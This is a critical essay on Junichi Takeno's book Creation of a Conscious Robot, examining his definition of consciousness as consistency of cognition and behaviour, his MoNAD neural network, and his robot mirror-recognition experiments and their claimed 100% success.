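# Junichi Takeno's Creation of a Conscious Robot: its argument, its mirror experiments and its reception

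## The book, its author and the question it tries to answer

*Creation of a Conscious Robot* (2012) is a book on machine consciousness by Junichi Takeno, a Japanese roboticist who spent most of his career at Meiji University. Takeno argues that consciousness arises when a system's cognition and behavior are consistent with each other, and he describes a small neural network he designed around this idea. He claims that a small robot running the network recognized its own image in a mirror, which he considers a world first.

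The publisher promotes the book as an answer to two shortcomings of computers: they have no good way of combining information from different senses, such as sight, hearing and smell (cognitive scientists call this the binding problem), and they have no mechanism for coordinating different behaviors toward an object. The publisher promises that with Takeno's ideas, machines "will have their own feelings" and act on a consciousness of their own. Takeno makes almost equally bold claims in his papers.

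### From robot eyes to robot minds

Takeno became interested in consciousness while developing cameras to serve as a robot's eyes. He had earned his doctorate in engineering at Meiji University in 1979 and begun working on robots around 1980, when computers had just become small enough to sit on a desk. In the university's *The world has started paying attention to robots with human consciousness* (2018), a short account of his research, he recalls wondering, "Do robots see?" A robot could use camera images to steer around an obstacle, but did it see the obstacle, or did it just turn when certain numbers changed? And what was the robot failing to do that people do when they see?

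Takeno decided that the answer had to do with consciousness, and that he should try to build a conscious robot. By his own account, nobody else was thinking along these lines, and other researchers ignored or condemned the project.

Takeno had an established career in robotics, though. In the career summary at the back of his booklet *The Self-Aware Robot* (2006), he lists two years as a trustee of the Robotics Society of Japan, a period in charge of its journal *Advanced Robotics*, and visiting posts at Karlsruhe University in Germany in 1989 and 1994. He remained a professor in Meiji's computer science department until March 2021, then became president of the Heuristics Science Research Institute. The institute's own press published the 2006 booklet, so it is best regarded as self-published.

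In the booklet he also explains why he wanted a conscious robot. He thought artificial intelligence was at a deadlock and that machines with something like human consciousness would break it. He imagined a car that would carry on safely and park itself if its driver passed out, an interpreter that understood and made jokes, and a nursing robot that noticed how its patient felt. Some cars now pull over for an unconscious driver and language models translate jokes, and engineers built both without a theory of consciousness. That weakens this part of his practical case, though his question about seeing has held up better.

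### The mirror test, and why a robot should take it

Takeno needed an ability that seems to require consciousness and that an experimenter can observe from outside, and he chose recognizing oneself in a mirror. In an interview that Wendland, Lahn and Vetter (2021) published as *Roboter werden bald ein Bewusstsein besitzen* ("Robots will soon possess consciousness"), he traces his approach to a dark Sunday evening in Freiburg, Germany. He and his family were looking for a restaurant when he noticed another Asian family coming up quickly on the right, along the shopfronts. A moment later he realized that he was seeing his own family reflected in the unlit windows. The reflections were only silhouettes, so he concluded that he must have recognized his family by their movement. He thought that two-year-olds might recognize themselves in a mirror the same way.

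It is a good observation, and the later experiments depend on it, since his robots compare movements and ignore looks. But when Takeno walked down that street, he already knew what a reflection was and had an idea of himself. Movement told him which figure was him, but it didn't give him that idea. Whether a robot that matches movements also has an idea of itself is an open question throughout his project.

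Psychologists had been studying self-recognition for decades by then, mostly with the mirror test, or mark test, which the American psychologist Gordon Gallup introduced in 1970. Gallup gave four young chimpanzees, each alone in a room, a full-length mirror for 80 hours in all. At first they threatened the reflection as if it were a stranger. Later they used it to groom parts of their bodies that they could not otherwise see, to pick their noses and to make faces. Gallup then anesthetized them and painted red dye on one eyebrow ridge and the opposite ear. Once dry, the dye had practically no smell or feel. Without a mirror, the chimpanzees hardly touched the marked spots. When the mirror was returned, they touched them repeatedly, and some inspected or sniffed their fingers afterward. Since they could discover the marks only by using the mirror, Gallup took this as evidence that they recognized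 themselves.

*A Robot Succeeds in 100% Mirror Image Cognition* (Takeno, 2008) lists chimpanzees, orangutans, dolphins, Indian elephants and magpies as species that have passed the mirror test, and adds that human children pass it at about two years old. The evidence for the elephants and magpies is weaker than it looks. Only one of three elephants in the best-known study touched its mark, and in 2020 researchers who repeated the magpie experiment with more birds failed to get the original result.

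Researchers also disagree about what passing the test means. The psychologist Daniel Povinelli has suggested that an animal might treat the reflection as a peculiar object that it can control by moving, and might use it to find the mark without recognizing the reflection as itself. Takeno uses his own term, mirror image cognition, for recognizing that the image in a mirror is one's own. Povinelli's suggestion is especially awkward for him because his experiments involve no mark. They measure how well the robot's movements agree with those of the thing in front of it, which is the kind of relationship Povinelli had in mind.

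Takeno uses a robot because, he argues, one can watch a chimpanzee or a child begin to recognize itself but cannot follow the internal steps that produce the behavior. In a robot, he writes, "all parts and details" are open to scientific demonstration. So he proposes to build a robot that can recognize itself, take it apart, and learn from it how people recognize themselves. In the interview with Wendland, he makes the same point about the self. He says nobody has ever located the human self directly, whereas the robot's self is a symbol that a program generates and anyone can check. He also hoped for medical benefits, including treatments for schizophrenia and artificial limbs that their owners would accept as their own.

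The first half of this argument is clearly right, because we can open up a robot to study it, which we can't do with a toddler. Takeno doesn't give enough support for the second half, since a working robot shows one way to do a task and there may be many others. He insists on this point himself when he discusses his competitors. He acknowledges that engineers such as Kevin Gold and Pentti Haikonen had claimed success in mirror tests with machines, but he calls their work an "engineering-based approach" that cannot account for human cognition and consciousness. He groups himself with researchers such as Jun Tani, Mitsuo Kawato and Igor Aleksander, who he thinks treat consciousness as a physical phenomenon to reproduce in a machine.

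By Takeno's own standard, a robot's success in front of a mirror proves little. His robot is supposed to differ from other engineering-based robots because he started from a definition of consciousness and built the machine to fit it, so the difference depends on that definition being right.

### Two things the word "consciousness" can mean

The kind of consciousness in question matters here. In 1995 the philosopher Ned Block distinguished two kinds. Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience, such as what it is like to taste coffee or have a toothache. A system has access consciousness when information is available to it for reasoning, reporting and controlling action, whether or not it feels anything.

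Block argued that either kind of consciousness can occur without the other. Someone deep in conversation may suddenly notice that a drill has been going outside for some time. Block suggests that she was hearing the noise all along but only now can think about it or mention it. He also imagined a person with a blind region in his visual field who finds himself knowing what is there, and can say so and act on it, with no visual experience of it.

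Takeno's case for using a robot works for only one of these senses, access. Inspecting a robot's program can show whether information about its own movements reaches the parts that control its motors, which bears directly on access. But someone could read every number in the machine and still not know whether any of it feels like anything, so on that question the robot is no easier to examine than the chimpanzee.

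The essay *Can a robot pass the mirror test?*, on the website Conscious Robots, accepts that Takeno's robots pass the test in some way. Its author is reluctant to call them self-conscious but would credit them with "a-consciousness" (access consciousness) of the image they recognize.

Takeno wants more than that. He knew about the problem of experience, and gave a chapter of his 2006 booklet to the origin of qualia, the felt qualities of experience. Yet in his 2008 paper he deals with the problem in one sentence, saying that consciousness is subjective but that he and his colleagues "deem it to be a physical phenomenon" and build it. In the 2018 Meiji account he writes that a robot feels pleased when it processes information smoothly and feels discomfort when an obstacle makes the flow stagnate. This clearly defines two states of a program, but it doesn't explain why either of them should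 be pleasant or unpleasant for the robot.

### What is in the book

Takeno's book runs to 255 pages, in twelve chapters and two appendices. Most of it is preparation for the new claim, which takes up somewhat less than a third.

After the introduction, the book has a chapter on the story of robots, one on the story of the human brain, and a long one on human consciousness and the mind. The next two chapters are about individual scientists, Valentino Braitenberg and Rodney Brooks. Braitenberg, a neuroscientist, imagined very simple vehicles with sensors wired to their motors. A vehicle flees a light when its sensors are wired to its wheels one way, and charges at the light when the wires are crossed. An onlooker will describe the first vehicle as afraid and the second as aggressive, although there is almost nothing inside either. Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology,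 built real machines along similar lines. He stacked simple layers that each linked sensing directly to acting, and argued in a 1991 paper that intelligent behavior does not need an internal model of the world.

Both are natural starting points for someone who thinks that the mind has to do with behavior. But Takeno differs from Brooks on internal models. In the network he describes in his 2008 paper, one of the two information loops exists to carry representations.

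Chapter 7 is about artificial neural networks and machine evolution, and chapter 8 is about machine consciousness. Takeno makes his original claim in chapter 9, "New Architecture of Robot Consciousness and the Robot Mind", which is the longest in the book, and chapter 10, "Physical Demonstration of Successful Mirror Image Cognition by a Robot". The main text ends with a short chapter of observations on self-awareness and a conclusion. In the first appendix, Takeno responds to readers of a news story about his robot. The second is about the safety and ethics of robots.

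Takeno had already published the substance of the claim in papers, and it is the papers that allow a reader to check it.

### From the first papers to the second edition

The work began about a decade before the book. Komatsu and Takeno (2010), in *Research and Development of Conscious Robot*, cite papers from 2003 and 2005 for the original mirror experiments. In August 2004 Takeno's collaborator Keita Inaba and colleagues published a paper whose title states the central thesis, "Consistency between recognition and behavior creates consciousness". Takeno dates the success in front of the mirror to 1 September that year. The main report is Takeno, Inaba and Suzuki (2005), *Experiments and examination of mirror image cognition using a small robot*, a six-page paper for a robotics conference in Finland in June 2005.

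That December the Discovery Channel's website ran a story about the robot, and a great many people argued about it online. Takeno answered them in *The Self-Aware Robot*, which bears the date 1 August 2006, his fifty-sixth birthday. (In the 2008 paper he cites the booklet as a work of August 2005. That must be a slip, since it is a reply to an article from December 2005.)

The December 2008 paper is his fullest journal account of the result. He writes that by then the importance of the success had become clearer to him, and he had reconsidered the experiments in light of the comments. The "100%" in the paper's title is Takeno's claim of complete success, not the rate at which the robot's movements agreed with those of its reflection, which was about 70%. The book followed in August 2012, with a copyright date of 2013.

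The second edition, Takeno's *Self-Aware Robots: On the Path to Machine Consciousness*, appeared a decade later, in 2022. Eleven of the twelve chapters keep their titles. In chapter 11, "Further Developments" replaces the observations on self-awareness. The new subjects include robots that "know the unknown", Pavlovian robots, and a model of consciousness with multiple personality disorder. The mirror demonstration remains in chapter 10. The new title is more cautious because it refers to a path to machine consciousness rather than the creation of a conscious robot.

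### Other Japanese books on robots and minds

By 2004, at least one other Japanese engineer had asked whether a robot could have a mind. Tadashi Kitamura had published a book with that question as its title, *Robotto wa kokoro o motsu ka* ("Can a robot have a mind?"), in 2000. Takeno cites four pages of it in his booklet, along with an article on robot consciousness that Kitamura and two co-authors published in *Advanced Robotics* the same year. Kitamura treated the question as one of design. In the chapter *What is the self of a robot?* (2002), he sets out a "consciousness architecture" for a mobile robot and offers it as a model of human consciousness. This is close to Takeno's own program of trying to understand consciousness by building it.

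Takashi Maeno of Keio University, an engineer who worked on touch sensors and robot hands, reached a very different view. His popular book on why the brain made the mind, *Nō wa naze "kokoro" o tsukutta no ka*, came out in November 2004, two months after the date Takeno gives for his robot's success. Its subtitle presents a "passive consciousness hypothesis" as the solution to the riddle of the "I". In *How to Make a Conscious Robot*, Maeno (2005) explains the hypothesis to roboticists. He proposes that intellect, feeling and will are produced by an unconscious system, a recurrent network (one that feeds earlier results back in as input) with many distributed parts. The conscious system only monitors the results, experiences them afterward and stores them in memory. In a short essay for Keio, *ロボットの身体と心を作る* ("Making a robot's body and mind"), Maeno rewrites Descartes to match: I think, but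 that is only an illusion.

Maeno's account does address phenomenal consciousness. He holds that the vivid quality of experience is an illusion that the brain defines, so an engineer who wants a conscious robot only has to reproduce the illusion. Many philosophers would object that an illusion of feeling pain is already a feeling. Takeno also uses recurrent networks, but he gives consciousness a much more active role. He considers it part of the process by which a robot understands an action and carries it out, whereas Maeno thinks it arises after the processing is finished.

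## Takeno's definition of consciousness and the network built on it

Takeno bases his robots on a definition of consciousness. In his 2008 paper, he writes that "consistency of cognition and behavior is the origin of consciousness." By cognition he means understanding. In the 2006 booklet, he explains that consciousness keeps information about how to behave consistent with information about how to understand that behavior. On Takeno's view, a woman waving to a friend is conscious of waving because the information that moves her arm agrees with the information that lets her recognize a wave.

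Takeno had a design by June 2002, when he applied for a Japanese patent on "How to make a consciousness of robot". The 2008 paper sets out the project in five stages: define consciousness, turn the definition into a conceptual model, turn the model into a neural network, put the network in a robot, and have the robot recognize itself in a mirror.

### From mirror neurons to a definition

Takeno begins with mirror neurons, which Giacomo Rizzolatti and his colleagues at the University of Parma discovered in macaque monkeys. These cells fire when a monkey performs an action and also when it watches someone else perform it. In *Consistency between Cognition and Behavior Creates Consciousness*, Inaba and Takeno take these cells as a sign that brains use the same machinery to recognize an action and to perform it, and that this machinery supports imitation.

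Takeno also cites the psychologists Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore, who reported in 1977 that newborns copy facial gestures. He accepts the theory that children discover themselves and other people through imitation.

Inaba and Takeno see a similar development in human evolution. The psychologist Merlin Donald proposed in his mimesis theory that our ancestors communicated by imitation long before they could speak. Inaba and Takeno write that people were hunting in groups and dividing up work 1.5 million years ago, but have had language for at most 500,000 years. They conclude that human self-consciousness arose from learning by imitation.

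Takeno's last source is philosophy, mainly that of Edmund Husserl, the German founder of phenomenology (the study of experience as it appears to the person having it). Takeno works from ten properties of consciousness that he draws from Husserl. In his interview with Wendland and colleagues, he names three: consciousness belongs to a first person, has an orientation, and involves expectation. In the 2008 paper, he adds that people can be aware that they are aware and, following the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, that consciousness is inseparable from the body.

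He then concludes that being aware that one is behaving is an important part of consciousness. He also asserts that "to think is just identical to behaving," and arrives at his definition.

The evidence for these steps varies a lot. Mirror neurons are real, but their role in imitation is doubtful. Oztop, Kawato (whom Takeno counts as an ally) and Arbib (2006) point out that theorists credit mirror neurons with action understanding, imitation and language, but only the first is well developed in monkeys. Macaques also usually fail the mirror test, so having mirror neurons can't be enough for self-recognition. The evidence that newborns imitate is disputed too. A 2016 study by Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues followed 106 infants through their first weeks and found no good evidence of imitation. Donald's theory is a reconstruction of prehistory that nobody can test directly, and Husserl's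 properties describe experience without explaining what produces it.

Even if we grant all of this, the definition doesn't follow. Inaba and Takeno argue that self-consciousness grew out of imitation and that imitation works through consistency of cognition and behavior, so they define consciousness as that consistency. By the same reasoning, we could mistakenly define writing as counting, because writing grew out of bookkeeping in ancient Mesopotamia and bookkeeping works by counting. The first steps give some support to the modest claim that perceiving and acting share machinery, but the step from shared machinery to consciousness is a stipulation, as Takeno more or less acknowledges when he refers to "my subjective definition of consciousness."

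### Inside a MoNAD

Takeno turned the definition into a small recurrent network called a MoNAD, or Module of Nerves for Advanced Dynamics. The name also alludes to monads, the basic, mind-like units of reality in Leibniz's philosophy. The chapter on the architecture, *New Architecture of Robot Consciousness and the Robot Mind*, is fifty pages long, but a single MoNAD is fairly simple.

At each step a MoNAD receives three inputs: information from outside, such as readings from the robot's infrared sensors; the robot's previous behavior; and the previous representation, a set of labels for what the robot and the other were doing a moment ago. All three reach a shared group of neurons, which Komatsu and Takeno call the "primitive representation" and describe as the core that makes cognition and behavior consistent.

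The network then produces two outputs. One is a command to the motors. The other is a new representation, with separate labels for the robot and the other. Both outputs return as inputs at the next step, which gives the MoNAD its two loops:

- In the bodily loop, the motor command comes back as information about what the robot has just done.
- In the representational loop, the new label for what the robot recognizes (the cognition representation) becomes the label that guides its next action (the behavior representation). A higher-level MoNAD can step in here and write a different label, which is how Takeno stacks modules into larger systems.

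The loops cross at the shared neurons, which Takeno compares to mirror neurons. Because the same neurons serve both tasks, training the network to recognize an action also changes how it performs the action, and vice versa. Akimoto and Takeno added in *A Study of a Conscious Robot* (2010) that the representational loop lets a robot generate "artificial inner thoughts and expectations", since one representation can lead to another.

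Takeno describes the returning motor command as a bodily sensation, which overstates what it is. In the papers it is a copy of the command the module sent to the motors, so a robot with a jammed wheel would receive the same signal as if it had moved.

The following example illustrates the sequence but doesn't come from Takeno's experiments. Its codes for the three movements (advance 00, stop 01, retreat 11) come from *Learning Efficiency of Consciousness System for Robot Using Artificial Neural Network* (Shoubaky and Sharari, 2014), which describes nearly the same design under the name "ModNAD" without citing Takeno. In the example, a robot has been trained to imitate a partner, and both are standing still at first.

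| Step | Partner's movement | Robot's previous movement | Previous representation | New representation | New command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop (01) | Stop (01) | Both stopped | Both stopped | Stop (01) |
| 2 | Advance (00) | Stop (01) | Both stopped | Partner advancing, self stopped | Advance (00) |
| 3 | Advance (00) | Advance (00) | Partner advancing, self stopped | Both advancing | Advance (00) |

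At step 2 the partner starts to advance. The network detects that the partner is advancing and the robot is not, and outputs a command for the robot to advance. At step 3 that command is fed back as the robot's previous movement, so the network registers both as advancing and their behaviors agree. In the mirror experiments, the robot measures how often the behaviors agree, called the coincidence rate, and uses it to identify what it is looking at.

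A network like this does very little. Shoubaky and Sharari trained their imitation module on just 27 patterns, the number of combinations of three inputs with three possible values each. A programmer could replace the trained module with a 27-row table, and the robot would behave the same way. The table's output would still depend on the robot's last movement and last representation. Takeno would presumably object that a table has no shared neurons, but he gives no reason why shared neurons would matter apart from what the robot can do.

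Takeno emphasizes the second loop most. He told Wendland that it recognizes a representation of the first loop's situation, which he calls a kind of "supercognition", and that this allows a MoNAD to recognize itself, the other, and the relationship between them. This is his answer to Husserl's point that we can be aware of being aware. The loop does give the system information about its own activity, but so does a computer's task manager, which tracks what every other program is doing, and hardly anyone thinks a task manager is self-aware.

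### The early learning experiments

Before using the design in robots, Inaba and Takeno checked whether joining cognition and behavior in one network would slow down learning. They used the logical operations NOT and XOR as stand-ins. NOT turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. XOR ("exclusive or") gives 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1, and is harder for a network to learn. Inaba and Takeno trained the networks on three-bit inputs by backpropagation, a standard method that adjusts a network's connections to reduce its errors, and stopped when the error dropped below 0.01.

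They first trained a three-layer network on each operation separately. Then they joined two such networks into one with five layers by making the output layer of the "cognition" half also the input layer of the "behavior" half.

| Network | Training steps needed |
|---|---|
| XOR alone | 750 |
| NOT alone | 139 |
| XOR as cognition, NOT as behavior | 750 |
| NOT as cognition, XOR as behavior | 427 |

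When XOR came first, NOT learned much more slowly than it did alone, because its input came from a layer that was still making mistakes. The joined network took as long to learn as XOR alone. When NOT came first, the joined network finished well before XOR alone did. Inaba and Takeno suggest that the outputs of NOT happened to make XOR easier to learn. They also tried other operations and report that joining never made learning slower overall.

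They also tested feedback by chaining three operations that together return the original input, so that the last output could serve as the next first input. Without the loop, the network learned the task in 171 steps. When they closed the loop while the output was still as much as 1.2 away from its target, the network was training on its own inaccurate output and had not learned the task after 1,000 steps. When they waited until the gap was down to 0.8, it took 350 steps, and at 0.4 it took 163.

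That is a useful engineering result. The speed comparisons are weaker because Inaba and Takeno give only one count for each arrangement in the table, and such counts usually vary with a network's random starting point. A gap as small as that between 171 and 163 could easily be due to chance.

None of this is evidence about consciousness, because learning quickly isn't a sign of it. The experiments also don't really test Takeno's idea that understanding an action and performing *that same action* use consistent information. XOR and NOT are different operations, and the joined network just passes the result of one to the other.

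### Emotion and the detection of the unknown

Takeno makes much larger claims for the design. Suzuki, Inaba and Takeno write that the definition "explains almost all conscious behaviors of humans" (*Conscious Robot That Distinguishes Between Self and Others and Implements Imitation Behavior*, 2005).

Emotion is one example. In Komatsu and Takeno's robot, one MoNAD represents pain when the robot bumps into the mirror, and another represents "solitude" when the robot moves too far away and loses its reflection. Two more represent pleasant and unpleasant feelings, based on these signals and on whether the robot is imitating successfully. A final module combines the feelings with the robot's other information and influences what the robot does next.

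This captures part of what emotions are for. Pain makes animals stop doing whatever is hurting them, and a robot with a signal that does the same may survive longer. But the designers chose which signal to call pain. In Shoubaky and Sharari's version, "lots of pain" is the bit string 111. If they had labeled it "urgent course correction", the robot would have behaved identically, and we'd be less tempted to feel sorry for it.

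In his account for Meiji University, Takeno says that smooth information flow is pleasure and blocked flow is discomfort. Akimoto and Takeno's 2010 experiment gives this idea a measurable form. They taught a small robot to recognize three colors with its camera. It advanced when it saw green, stopped when it saw red and backed up when it saw blue. Then they showed it black, which it hadn't learned.

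Each time the robot saw a color, its MoNAD ran repeatedly until the error between its cognition and behavior representations fell below 0.0002, when the robot treated them as consistent. Each representation had five bits, three for the color and two for the robot's behavior. Reaching consistency took three or four rounds of computation for the learned colors and five to ten for black. As the rounds for black added up, the robot's feeling module went to "very unpleasant", a pain light came on, and the robot rocked back and forth, its designated response to an unfamiliar color.

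The network explains this better than it explains any of the other phenomena Takeno wants to cover. It had not been trained on black, and the number of rounds it needed was a usable sign that something was new. But black was the only unfamiliar color tested, and Akimoto and Takeno chose it because they expected it to be easy, so a murky green would have been a better test.

Their interpretation also raises a problem for the definition. They call the unpleasant state "pain of the heart" and compare it to phantom pain, which amputees feel in a missing limb. They hypothesize that phantom pain arises because consistency between cognition and behavior has broken down. But an amputee with phantom pain is fully conscious. If consistency generates consciousness, it is odd that losing it produces such a vivid experience. Takeno could reply that the rest of the patient's brain stays consistent, but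 he would then need to say how much consistency consciousness requires and in which parts of the brain.

### Qualia, symbols and binding

Inaba and Takeno also argue that the quale of red is the act of feeling red, or more exactly the memory of such an act, rather than the color itself. Since they hold that behavior is subjective, they conclude that this removes the problem of subjectivity.

This is just renaming. Behavior is normally what others can observe about a person, which is why psychologists who distrusted talk of inner experience studied behavior instead. Inaba and Takeno can call behavior subjective only by counting feeling as part of it, but feeling is what they had to explain.

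Takeno does better with the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described in 1990. Harnad asked how symbols in a machine could mean anything if the machine only relates them to other symbols, and compared this to trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Takeno writes that a MoNAD solves the problem because it learns how its symbols relate to the environment. His robot's label for green does have some connection to the world, since it depends on what is in front of the camera and affects what the robot does. But Harnad had already suggested using neural networks to link symbols to sensory categories, and Takeno's robot is a very small example of that approach. Its trainers picked its few labels and paired them with the right inputs, so it doesn't show how a machine could acquire a concept that nobody had prepared for it.

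Takeno deals with the binding problem in one sentence, asserting that a MoNAD solves it by cycling between cognition and behavior. A system that solves the problem keeps each object's features together, so that it doesn't register a green square when it looks at a red square and a green circle. Akimoto and Takeno's robot identified one color at a time, and the mirror robots tracked the movement of a single partner. Neither had to keep the features of two objects apart, so these experiments don't support the claim.

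### Does the definition make the robot conscious?

The obvious objection is that Takeno's robot is conscious only by stipulation. He defined consciousness as arising from a certain kind of consistency, built a machine with that consistency, and called the machine conscious. Anyone could do the same with a different definition. If Maeno built a robot on his passive consciousness hypothesis, it would be conscious by his definition but could fail Takeno's. Takeno told Wendland that his group assumes everyone has the same picture of human consciousness, but he and Maeno clearly don't.

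Takeno replies in the 2008 paper that if researchers always put off defining consciousness, they will never take even a first step toward understanding it. In the booklet he describes a method that he attributes to Husserl, in which researchers form a hypothesis, which may be subjective at first, check it against the phenomena, and use the results to form a better one that more people accept.

I think he's right about that much. Waiting for everyone to agree on a definition would mean waiting forever, and scientists have often started with rough definitions and improved them. But a provisional definition has to be able to fail, and it's hard to see how Takeno's could. He notes that the MoNAD can explain many phenomena of consciousness, and adds that this is natural because he derived his definition from knowledge of those phenomena. That makes the agreement much less impressive. To test the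 claim that consistency *generates* consciousness, he would need a way to tell whether a system is conscious without already assuming the definition, and he hopes the mirror will provide one.

Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and a large group of colleagues have proposed a different approach, which doesn't rely on any one definition. They described it in a 2023 report and then in a journal article, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025). They draw a list of indicators from what several leading scientific theories of consciousness imply a conscious system would have to do. The 2023 report lists fourteen. A system with more of them is a better candidate for consciousness, though no indicator is decisive. The method assumes that the right kind of computation could be enough for consciousness. Takeno also believes this, but many philosophers dispute it.

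A MoNAD has one of these indicators, recurrence. This indicator comes from the neuroscientist Victor Lamme's theory that we see consciously when later stages of visual processing send signals back to earlier ones. Recurrence alone is weak evidence of consciousness, because speech recognition and phone keyboards used recurrent networks for years and few people thought those systems were conscious. The same theory also suggests a more demanding indicator, that the system forms organized, integrated representations of what it perceives. A MoNAD falls far short of that, since it represents "partner advancing" with only a few bits.

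Takeno's larger systems come a little closer to some of the other indicators. The color robot checks whether its own representations agree, which crudely resembles the self-monitoring that some theories require. The copy of the motor command might help a robot learn how its movements change what it senses, which is another indicator, although Takeno's robots learn from prepared examples. The module that combines feelings with other information looks slightly like a global workspace, a central store that shares information with the whole system, but Takeno hasn't shown that it works like one. I'd count one indicator and a few faint resemblances, which makes the robot a poor candidate for consciousness.

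Other theorists face this problem too. In 2007 Michael Herzog, Michael Esfeld and Wulfram Gerstner argued that many prominent theories of consciousness, taken literally, apply to networks of fewer than ten neurons. Defenders of these theories have to either accept that such networks are conscious or explain what is missing. Takeno accepts that they are conscious, at least in the case of his own network.

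## The mirror experiments and the claim of 100% success

Takeno carried out the original mirror experiments with the Khepera II, a commercial robot about the size of a hockey puck. It sensed its surroundings with infrared light, and the mirror in front of it reflected 98% of that light. (An ordinary mirror reflects about 85%, according to Takeno.)

Three MoNADs controlled the robot. The imitation MoNAD identified what the thing in front of the robot was doing and drove the motors to copy it. The distance MoNAD moved the robot back when that thing was too close and forward when it was too far away. The settlement MoNAD restrained the other two. Takeno stresses that the settlement MoNAD is not a little commander inside the robot, because its behavior depends on what the other two send it.

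A blue LED lit up whenever the program computed that the robot and its partner were behaving alike, and the coincidence rate is the share of the time it was lit. The LED also came on about half the time in front of a different robot, so the light alone was not a sign of self-recognition.

### The partners and their scores

In the 2008 paper, Takeno compares three partners for the robot. The first was its own reflection. The second was another Khepera that took commands from the first robot through a cable, so that it would make the same movements. For the third, Takeno removed the cable and gave the other Khepera its own copy of the conscious system, and the two robots imitated each other.

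Komatsu and Takeno repeated the work in 2010 with a different small robot, the e-puck, and a larger system that included the MoNADs for feelings. They also added a condition in which they deliberately delayed the commands sent through the cable.

| Partner | Khepera II (2008) | e-puck (2010) |
|---|---|---|
| Own reflection | about 70% | about 95% |
| Identical robot driven by cable | about 60% | about 76% |
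| The same, with a delay | not tested | about 36% |
| Independent identical robot | about 50% | about 49% |

Takeno attributes the order of the 2008 results to differences in complexity. With the reflection, only the imperfect mirror and stray infrared light could interfere. The cable-driven robot had its own wheel friction and slightly different motors and sensors, and the independent robot also had its own program.

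This is a sensible explanation of the order, but a reflection can't move differently from the thing it reflects. The program was wrong whenever it computed that the Khepera and its reflection were moving differently, which was about 30% of the time. So the 70% figure mainly measures how well the robot sensed and processed movement.

The experiments also lack an obvious control, since neither paper reports a test with a plain wall. Infrared sensors like the Khepera's send out light and measure how much comes back. More light comes back as the robot approaches a white wall, much as it does when a reflection or another robot approaches. It is therefore unclear whether the robot would have mistaken a wall for its own reflection.

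The experiments in the 2005 paper included a fourth partner, a robot that moved at random, as Raúl Arrabales describes in *Can a robot pass the mirror test?* That condition could help show how much agreement imitation produces when the partner isn't responding. Takeno left it out of the 2008 account.

Neither the 2008 paper nor the 2010 paper gives the number of trials or any measure of how much the rates varied from trial to trial. These omissions matter because the gaps in the 2008 results are only ten points wide. If each rate came from 100 separate comparisons, a gap of ten points or more between two partners would appear about one time in seven even with no real difference between them. With 1,000 comparisons, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. Takeno says the three rates never crossed as they changed, which is somewhat reassuring, but a reader can't tell whether the rates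 came from few comparisons or many.

The 2010 results are less clear-cut. Komatsu and Takeno credit the added feelings with helping the robot avoid disturbances, but they also changed the robot, so they can't tell how much each change contributed to the rise from 70% to 95%. The cable-driven robot scored higher than the reflection for a while, before the two robots gradually fell out of sync. With a delay, the cable-driven robot scored lower than the independent one, even though it still executed every command.

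### How 70% became 100%

Takeno's argument for complete success has four steps:

1. The cable-driven robot moves on the first robot's orders, as a hand or foot does, so it is part of the first robot's self.
2. The reflection always has a higher coincidence rate than the cable-driven robot.
3. The reflection is therefore closer to the self than a part of the self is.
4. So the robot has recognized the reflection as itself, and recognition is 100%.

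The "100%" refers to how often the reflection ranked first among the robot's partners in its rate of agreement with the robot. The reflection could rank first every time with an agreement rate of 51%, 70% or 95%. Takeno also makes the claim conditional on all the robots having the same functional specifications.

The 2010 experiment makes the first step look doubtful. If obeying orders makes something part of the self, the delayed robot was still part of the self when the coincidence rate fell to 36%, and the rate failed to detect this. If being part of the self depends instead on a high coincidence rate, the cable is irrelevant. Komatsu and Takeno suggest that the robot had to stop treating its partner as part of itself once the delay lowered the rate, but say they have drawn no firm conclusion.

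The third step is worse, because something can match your movements without being part of you. Your shadow matches them better than a foot that has gone to sleep, but only the foot is part of you. Takeno concludes that the robot feels its mirror image to be part of its own body. A person who believed that about her reflection would have misunderstood mirrors. The chimpanzees in Gallup's experiment seemed to grasp that the reflection gave them information about a body on their side of the glass.

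Takeno also gives the robot a simpler rule for judging a single partner, by which a coincidence rate of 60% or above means the partner is the self. The reflection passes at 70% and the cable-driven robot at 60%, while the independent robot fails at 50%. If an unfamiliar robot, perhaps a faster one from another manufacturer, copied the Khepera's movements well enough to score 65%, the Khepera would classify it as itself. By the reasoning in step 3, that robot would even be closer to the Khepera than a part of the Khepera's own body.

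When Takeno describes the robot's design, he mentions only "a threshold value", without giving a number. The figure of 60% appears in his conclusions, where he ties it to the rate for a "part of the body", meaning the cable-driven robot. That robot passes because he based the threshold on its own score. Nothing in the paper indicates that he chose the number before seeing the results. If Komatsu and Takeno had set the e-puck's threshold the same way, it would have been 76%, and the Khepera's reflection would have fallen below it.

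Takeno recognizes much of this. He asks whether the robot can tell itself apart from any other robot, and answers, "No, it can't." If another robot moves or senses better than the first one, he writes, the first robot will judge it to be part of itself. He adds that no conceivable super-robot could outperform the mirror image. That may be true, and it would keep the reflection at the top of a ranking. But a robot facing a single partner has only one score to compare with a threshold. Someone could raise the threshold to just below the reflection's score, but they would first have to know which score belonged to the reflection, which is what the robot was supposed to find out.

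He turns the concession into a hypothesis that people could come to accept an artificial limb as their own if it performed better than the original. But the experiments didn't involve an artificial limb or a person.

### What the mark test asks for

Takeno's robot did much less than Gallup's chimpanzees. It had no mark to find, had no information about what it looked like, and did nothing to itself. The program computed a rate, and Takeno describes no change in the robot's behavior once the rate passed 60%.

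Takeno left out appearance because, he argues, people have never seen their own faces directly, so an experimenter shouldn't give the robot a complete description of itself in advance. This prevents the robot from passing simply by matching its reflection to a stored description. But he also says that a solution must explain how children come to recognize themselves at about age two, after failing to do so earlier, and the 2008 paper reports no such change in the robot.

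Self-recognition could still plausibly begin with movement. In *Robot in the mirror*, Hoffmann, Wang and colleagues (2020) cite a study that used films of children, some in step with the children's movements and some not, and found that movement can help children recognize themselves. They divide the mark test into three stages: identifying the figure in the mirror as oneself, noticing the mark, and reaching for it. On a generous reading, Takeno's robot performs the first stage. *Self Detection In Robots* calls this more limited ability self-detection, which means picking out one's own body by the timing of its movements. It may be an early step toward self-recognition, which requires much more.

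### Was Takeno's robot different from its rivals?

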